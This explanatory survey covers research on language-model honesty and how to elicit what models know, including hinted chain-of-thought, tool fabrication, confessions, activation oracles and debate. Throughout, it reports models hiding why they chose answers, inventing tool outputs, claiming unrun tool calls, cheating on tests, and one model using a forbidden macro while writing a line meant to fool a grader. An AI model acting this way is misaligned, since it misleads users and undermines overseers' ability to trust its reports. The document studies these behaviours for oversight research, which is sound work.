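| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. With a second classifier, which searched for key phrases before consulting other judges, the overall rate was 82.6%. The rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because models often mention the professor and then present the choice as the result of their own analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 figure, and Young attributes much of the difference to more explicit hints.

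Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. If the models changed their answers to 6% of the questions for unrelated reasons, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, that would account for about 120 of the 650 cases in the table's first row. In those cases, reasoning that never mentioned the hint would be accurate.

Young found no clear relation between a model's size and its faithfulness, but size is a poor measure of ability. Models that were more accurate on the questions without hints usually gave more faithful accounts, with a rank correlation of about 0.76, or 0.73 with the second classifier. This correlation, across 12 models from nine families, can't show that ability causes faithfulness. Young also cites an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though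 it used only one type of hint.

People who use these models often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. When Young searched for key phrases in each part separately, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 72.5% of its final answers. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the information, but a phrase search can't establish that. A final answer that just names an option says nothing false, but one that offers a chemical argument for an option the model chose because of a stolen answer key gives a false explanation.

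### Claims about actions

Language models increasingly work as agents, calling tools such as a search engine or a company database and reporting the results. False reports are easier to detect here because the software logs what the tools did.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) built 1,024 tasks in which the model has to call a tool that always returns something unusable. When the model was given instructions like those of a real product, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest by their definition. In those responses, the model either stated a value that the tool's output could not support, or declined to answer and invented a policy or a limit on its abilities as the reason.

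The rate of dishonest responses depended on how the tool failed. When the tool reported an error, there were none. When it reported success but returned a value that was blacked out, out of date, cut short or otherwise unusable, the rate reached 45.3%. The models could evidently report a failure when the tool labelled it as one. A blacked-out phone number should be just as obvious, so a model that supplies its own number has probably made it up. A model that gives an out-of-date figure may simply have missed the date.

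The rate also varied with the instructions, from 10.17% with neutral ones to 24.67% with the standard ones from CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents. None of the nine toolkits that Sethi and colleagues examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

Sometimes the software around a model causes the false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports how often 13 models claimed results from tools they had not used, in runs that ended with a wrong answer. The rates ranged from 0.0% to 42.5%. Among the commercial models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The software read the final answer first and ended the run before the tool started. The answer stated the result the model expected. With a different interface, one model, Qwen2.5-14B, called its tools in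 93.5% of runs instead of 61%. The rates therefore describe combinations of a model and its software, and a model with a high rate may be no less honest than one with a low rate.

There is also evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's most capable public model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they encourage models to misreport their work, Sol made false claims, including claims to have finished or checked something, four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra. Astra also made fewer factual errors in conversations where users had complained about earlier models.

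OpenAI designed and ran these tests on its own models, and the four-to-one ratio doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. But the more capable model was more honest in both tests. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, so this result probably reflects deliberate effort as well as capability. OpenAI also stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring than Sol's.

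### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A model can also misreport how sure it is. If it gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as with the zero-one score, it gains nothing by reporting its uncertainty accurately. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained in this way as systematically overconfident. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence after each answer and to reward that number with a proper scoring rule. Even after such training, the stated numbers cluster on a few values, and models give the same values to right and wrong answers.

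To see the drawback of this clustering, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so that it answers 60% correctly overall.

| What the model states | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 0.66 |
| 60% on every question | 0.48 |
| 90% on the easier half, 30% on the harder half | 0.30 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, but only the last row helps a user decide which answers to check.

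Training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee the last row's result, because it can only reinforce numbers that the model produces. A model that almost always writes 95% will seldom write 30%, even when 30% would earn a better score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the problem to a narrow initial range of stated confidences, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks when models learn to use a wider range before reinforcement learning begins.

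A model may already contain better estimates than the ones it states. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) analyzes a model's internal numbers at the point where it writes its confidence. Before calibration training, these numbers already varied with how sure the model ought to be, and training made that pattern clearer. After training, wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 were less than a tenth as common, and accuracy did not fall. This fits the idea that training helped the model state an existing estimate more accurately, although it could also have improved the estimate.

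Greater skill does not inevitably make a model overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes a method that uses errors in the model's stated confidence to adjust the network directly. This method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared on mathematics and code.

### Ignorance or false report

A model's wrong statement is a false report if it differs from the model's own best estimate, and reflects ignorance if it matches. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the estimate beyond the statement itself.

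| Failure | Evidence about the model's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to MASK's neutral questions | The model gives the same answer each time | Ignorance |
| Pressured statement that contradicts the neutral answers | Repeated answers without pressure | False report |
| Final answer gives another reason for a choice that the reasoning attributes to a hint | The reasoning itself | False report |
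| Reasoning never mentions the hint | Only the change of answer | Cannot tell |
| Invented value after a tool reports success | The unusable output was in the model's input | Often false report, but the model may have missed the problem |
| Result from a tool that the software never started | None | Cannot tell |
| High stated confidence in a wrong answer | Internal numbers, where researchers have examined them | Usually cannot tell |

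The reasoning that never mentions the hint resembles the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings. The hint may have changed the answer without the network forming an estimate that it had.

MASK gives the clearest cases. After GPT-4o made its statements, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases they could classify as honest or dishonest, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for most of the lies.

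It doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues define lying as involving intent, but they build the intent into the prompts and do not test for it in the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares the model to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the plan came from whoever wrote the script. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns against inferring beliefs and goals from the output of systems that can play many roles. These are good reasons not to attribute a motive to the model, but they don't make the statement honest. Friedl and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on motive, and a campaign's press statement misleads its readers either way.

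### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on the author's honesty. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs in enough detail for a small program to check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can call the numbers 2m and 2n and write their sum as 2(m + n), which is even. If the author writes 2(m − n) by mistake, Lean rejects the step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the author is a model that gives false answers to every other question.

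On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results from about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, and that a representative said about half the results had been published without full verification.

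A Lean check of the faulty argument would have caught the sign error. For manuscripts without a Lean check, readers have to trust the model, or OpenAI, until a mathematician has worked through the proof. That trust has been misplaced before. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems. After experts commented, it considered at least five likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The model probably didn't know about the mistake, since nothing suggests that it had spotted the error and hidden it, but a reader who can't check the proof is misled either way.

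Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. If a theorem about all even numbers were accidentally formalized as one about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of it, although no such numbers exist. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or worth having.

Lean can check a model's proof, but nothing comparable can check the model's account of how it found the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten earlier results from Astra, all with complete Lean proofs. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's announcement that each solution also came with the model's narration of its thinking. A proof gives reasons why a theorem is true, but the model might have reached it by a quite different route.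 Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first announcement did not mention. Lean would accept the step whether the model had recalled those papers or worked out the ideas itself.

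## Training and testing a system to report what it knows

Developers who want a model to say honestly how it found a proof have to train it to do so, examine its internal computations, or have someone challenge its claims. To test these methods, researchers need a system that knows an answer but states something else, and they need to know the true answer themselves. Such clear cases are rare in ordinary models, so researchers deliberately build models that behave this way.

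### Models with a fault built in

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 84 + 37, the model should accept 121 for Alice but only 221 for Bob. The team wrote 12 sets of questions like this and trained eight base models on each, producing 96 models.

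They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers, who can label only the easy questions and can't tell when the answers stop being true. A probe could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are nearly always the same on Alice's questions, but they differ on Bob's.

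The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and one trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

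Labels mattered a good deal. One method searches without labels for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the examples, including Bob's. The team also tested an alarm that flagged probe outputs far outside their usual range on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

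These models learned the truth in ordinary training, then learned the errors in a short extra round that changed them as little as possible. The truth may therefore be easier to find in them than in a model that learned from the start to satisfy a mistaken judge.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a test closer to Christiano and colleagues' vault, where the evidence itself can be false. This test's vault is a list in a short Python program and starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands. Three checks then test the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has already rewritten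 the shine and description checks.

A language model first learns to predict whether the checks will pass. The task is then to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond is there, using 5,000 simple programs in which nobody tampers, so the checks are right. In another 20,000 programs, all three checks pass half the time, and the diamond is gone in one in five of those cases. A detector that has only learned to predict whether the checks will pass is perfect on the simple programs, but when all three checks pass, it can't tell whether the diamond is there. Another of the four datasets uses stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes forges a bank's website instead. The techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but did worse than a detector trained on the true labels.

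Both benchmarks date from 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. Later tests use models trained to conceal what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published later that year by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, reports tests on three families of models that conceal knowledge. In one family, the model replies as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

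The technique that worked best in all three settings was to write the opening of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and have the model complete it, without looking inside the network. Presumably the models had learned to deny the secret when asked, but not to avoid it when continuing a text. A system that had learned to hide something more thoroughly might be harder to catch, so success on these models is a minimum requirement for an elicitation method.

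### Scoring reports that developers can check

AlphaFold's confidence score is an honest report because developers trained it against measured structures. Developers can train some of a language model's statements about itself in the same way, because they can run the model again and compare the statements with what it does.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, that has user and assistant roles plus an observer, which answers questions about the assistant. The assistant and the observer run on the same network, so the observer has access to whatever the assistant computed, but the observer's training rewards only accuracy.

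In the first of two training stages, the observer learns from examples with known answers. In half of them, it predicts something about the assistant's reply before seeing it, and the right answer comes from five sampled replies. In the other half, a hidden instruction makes the assistant behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the reply without seeing the instruction.

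The second stage is reinforcement learning on harder questions, such as how likely the assistant would be to behave a certain way if one detail of the prompt changed. Developers make the change, sample the assistant's replies, and use the Brier score to compare the observer's stated probability with the result. Throughout, extra training steps keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

Asking a model how it would answer an altered prompt is one way to check the reasons it gives. If a model reports that it chose an option because a professor favoured it, that explanation is hard to score directly. But it implies that deleting the professor from the prompt would usually change the answer, which anyone can test.

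The researchers tested the observer on situations it had not been trained on: answers that shift to please the user, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims to have run code or to be human, and estimates swayed by the model's own values. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting these behaviours.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
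| Training the assistant on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (described below) | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the main evidence that sharing a network helps. The larger models got the same training about Qwen but had no access to its internal numbers, and they did much worse. But they also did worse than an outside model with no special training, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons.

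These scores come from the probabilities the network gives each possible answer when it has to reply immediately. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability in words, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as that of an outside model reading the transcript. The network's statements leave out some of the information in its probabilities, as happened with the language models in the previous section that clustered their stated confidence on a few values.

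The method depends on transfer from questions developers can check to questions they can't. The held-out tests are encouraging because they measure transfer to new kinds of behaviour, but the researchers knew the answer in every test, since they needed it to calculate a score. The observer also learned only from what the assistant visibly did. The researchers leave open whether it may have become a good predictor of the assistant's behaviour without learning to report its internal estimates. They also advise against rewarding the assistant for a good report from the observer, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

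### Rewarding a confession only for its honesty

Many questions about a model's conduct have no answer key, so OpenAI tried using a second model as a judge instead. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a system message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. OpenAI calls this report a confession in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps the reward for the test and gets an additional reward for the admission.

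In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but still wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences. It then wrote in its confession that it had tried to meet the word counts and failed.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure appears to count cases in which both things happened, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it broke instructions half the time, and 22% if it broke them one time in five.

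OpenAI also trained the model against a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the weak judge rated the model's answers higher while a stronger judge rated them lower. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false one. This is a version of the argument that a direct translator does less work than an evaluation simulator, and the experiment supports it, at least for failures that leave traces in the transcript. When a shortcut leaves no trace, the model can deny it in one sentence, and the judge has nothing to check the denial against.

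Most of the failed confessions were honest mistakes, made because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its error. An incentive to be honest can't fix that, just as it could not have helped the people who chose the stockings on the right without knowing that position had influenced them.

Models may also confess falsely. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained student models to imitate 14 models, each with an implanted quirk. How often the students confessed to the quirk varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student that had imitated a harmless teacher also "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals related to maximising engagement and collecting data. These goals matched no implanted quirk and depended largely on the question. A confession is therefore weak evidence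 until someone has measured how often innocent models confess.

Other researchers have separated the honest role further from the assistant. *Split Personality Training* (2026), by Florian Dietz and colleagues, trains a second persona inside the same model to review what the main one did. Like the observer, this persona can use the model's internal numbers without having to defend the earlier answers as its own.

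### Reading the internal state

In all of these methods, the system being examined words its own reports. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used another model to word them instead. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about the original's activations, the numbers its layers compute.

A researcher runs the original model on a prompt and copies the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for each word. She then writes a question for the oracle, such as "What is the secret word?", with one placeholder for each copied list. At each placeholder, the program adds the copied list v to the oracle's own list h:

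h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. The scaling makes the added list as long as the one it joins, so activations from different sources arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the copied stretch. None of the training activations came from models with secrets. On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the network. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Techniques that don't look inside the network beat it on one of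 the three secret-keeping tasks.

The oracle also guesses, because it was never trained to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made up details when pressed for them. It also describes a problem called text inversion. The activations contain a lot of information about the nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct those words and answer from them. If a user has been writing about her daughter's wedding, the oracle might report that the model represents the user as a parent, which anyone could have inferred from the conversation.

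Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and let the oracle read several layers at once. The score on their benchmark, where zero means chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44, though they call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in convenience substantial. They also found that an oracle's probabilities can be more informative than its answers. The original oracle scored 50% at detecting sycophancy in a model's reasoning, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it generally gave "Yes" a higher probability when the reasoning was sycophantic (AUROC 0.83).

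Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps show which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions had one. Out of 1,000 questions, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that when an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better, with higher accuracy and the most useful confidence scores. Often, though, the auditor can't make such a list because she doesn't know what she is looking for.

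A deeper weakness is that the oracle is a copy of the model it examines. MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own, and 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. If an oracle doesn't mention submarines, the concept may be absent or the oracle may be unable to express it. The auditor therefore learns little about whether the model is fixated on submarines, unless she built the oracle from a model she already trusts.

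Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers people know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. One model turns an activation h into a short text z. A second model sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, and training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

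where R(z) is the rebuilt list of numbers. A text scores well only if it carries information about the activation, and nobody needs to know in advance what that information is. In the finished systems, the rebuilt lists captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

The two models could meet this objective by inventing a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. Some early runs produced garbled text, which the researchers avoided by first training both models on ordinary summaries. When they later paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, the reconstruction was almost as accurate, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

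Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a code tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that, and a separate technique for tracing causes inside the network supported this. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a task without using a macro, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The texts described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose that did not appear in the model's visible output.

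The best evidence that such texts describe something the model uses comes from editing them. Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. About half the time the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

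The texts also invent details at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring words. People can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they cannot directly check a claim that the model suspects a test, so the researchers tested such claims indirectly. They appeared more often during tests than in ordinary use, became more or less frequent when the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers towards or away from the idea of a test, and on the whole became rarer when the tests were more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates are not calibrated, so a figure of 20% does not mean the model believed it was under test 20% of the time.

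### Letting a weaker judge check an argument

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training by debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a system defend opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the copy she picks. The method requires no answer key and no access to the system's internals. The judge only has to settle the final point in dispute, even if she could not answer the original question herself. For example, a judge who cannot tell who is winning after a queen sacrifice can watch one debater play White and the other play Black, and after 20 moves she may see a checkmate. If honest claims are easier to defend than false ones, the best strategy is to tell the truth.

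In an early test of debate, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters, and weaker language models 76%, compared with 48%. But in experiments by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), the benefits were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and lacked only their ability.

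That is a problem, because a superhuman system differs from people largely in ability. A dishonest debater could present a 100-step argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described this difficulty in 2020. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras partly solved it with a form of debate in which one side breaks the problem into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

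Prover–verifier training trains both the model that writes answers and the model that judges them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied it to school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, estimates whether each is right. In honest rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in deceptive rounds for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also found the solutions from honest rounds easier to check. However, the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when trained on correct answers alone.

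Prover–verifier training fails where nobody has the correct answers to train on, or where the verifier is too weak to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Like debate, it also rewards arguments that survive scrutiny, which may not be the reasons that led the system to its answer.

### A system that only estimates probabilities

The methods above try to get honest answers out of systems that also earn rewards for something else. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose building a system with no such competing goal, which they call Scientist AI. It would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how probable a statement is:

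P(Y | D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | T),

where Y is the statement, D is the data and the sum runs over the theories T. If one theory has a probability of 0.7 and makes the statement 90% likely, and its only rival makes it 20% likely, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Human writing enters as evidence that somebody wrote it. A sentence about broken mirrors and bad luck would count as a fact about people, to be explained by their superstitions, instead of as a pattern to continue.

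Even a pure forecaster can influence events. A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it, so a forecaster scored on the outcome could do well by causing alarm. Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and asking only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer. They want the system to speed up science, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help people build more capable systems safely.

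This is a research plan, so it has no results yet. It would remove the incentive to please a judge, but it would not answer questions that the data can't settle. Suppose one theory is that the diamond is in the vault whenever the camera shows it, and another is that a thief sometimes fakes the picture and is never caught. If both fit the recorded data equally well, the data can't change the odds between them, and the system's answer about the diamond depends on the odds it started with. Nobody can sum over every possible theory, so a real system would have to approximate the sum, and a good score on checkable statements would not prove that the approximation was good for other statements.

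### What each method needs

The table compares the methods as their developers built or proposed them.

| Method | Checkable answers | Access to internals | Competent judge | System that uses language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Yes, for easy questions | Yes | No | No |
| Observer | Yes, from rerunning the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confessions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation oracles | Yes, for the training texts | Yes | No | Yes |
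| Natural language autoencoders | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debate | No | No | Yes | Not in games |
| Prover–verifier training | Yes | No | Yes, but it can start weak | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes, data to predict | No | No | Yes |

McGrath and colleagues showed that probes work on chess networks, and researchers could also use probes to look for human concepts in AlphaFold. Confessions make no sense for either system. A chess engine, for example, isn't given instructions that it could break, and it can't produce text.

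Debate works well for a game-playing engine when the question is who is winning, because the two sides can argue by playing moves, and the judge needs to know only the rules and how to recognise a won ending. Debate would not help with AlphaFold, because a dispute over a protein structure has to be settled in a laboratory. AlphaFold already partly resembles Scientist AI, since it makes predictions without acting and learned its confidence score under a proper scoring rule. But that score does not show what the prediction depended on.

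The observer's training method could supply some of that, although the existing version needs a language model. Rerunning a system on altered inputs produces correct answers that no existing dataset contains. Developers could add an output to AlphaFold that estimates how much its predicted structure would change without the related sequences. They could then remove the sequences, rerun the program and score the estimate. A chess engine could likewise learn to predict whether it would still give up its queen if the black pawn stood on h7 instead of h6. Both outputs would be numbers, and neither would require human ratings or language. However, they could answer only the questions that developers thought of beforehand.

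Turning an engine's activations into sentences requires a language model that can read them. LLAMIA showed that a language model can learn to use a chess network's activations, but its training rewarded commentary that another model rated highly. An autoencoder might do better, since it would reward comments from which a second model could rebuild the engine's activations. The two models would need to start with ordinary descriptions to keep their language readable. Chess has centuries of annotated games for this purpose, but AlphaFold would be harder because people have written far less about why particular proteins fold as they do.
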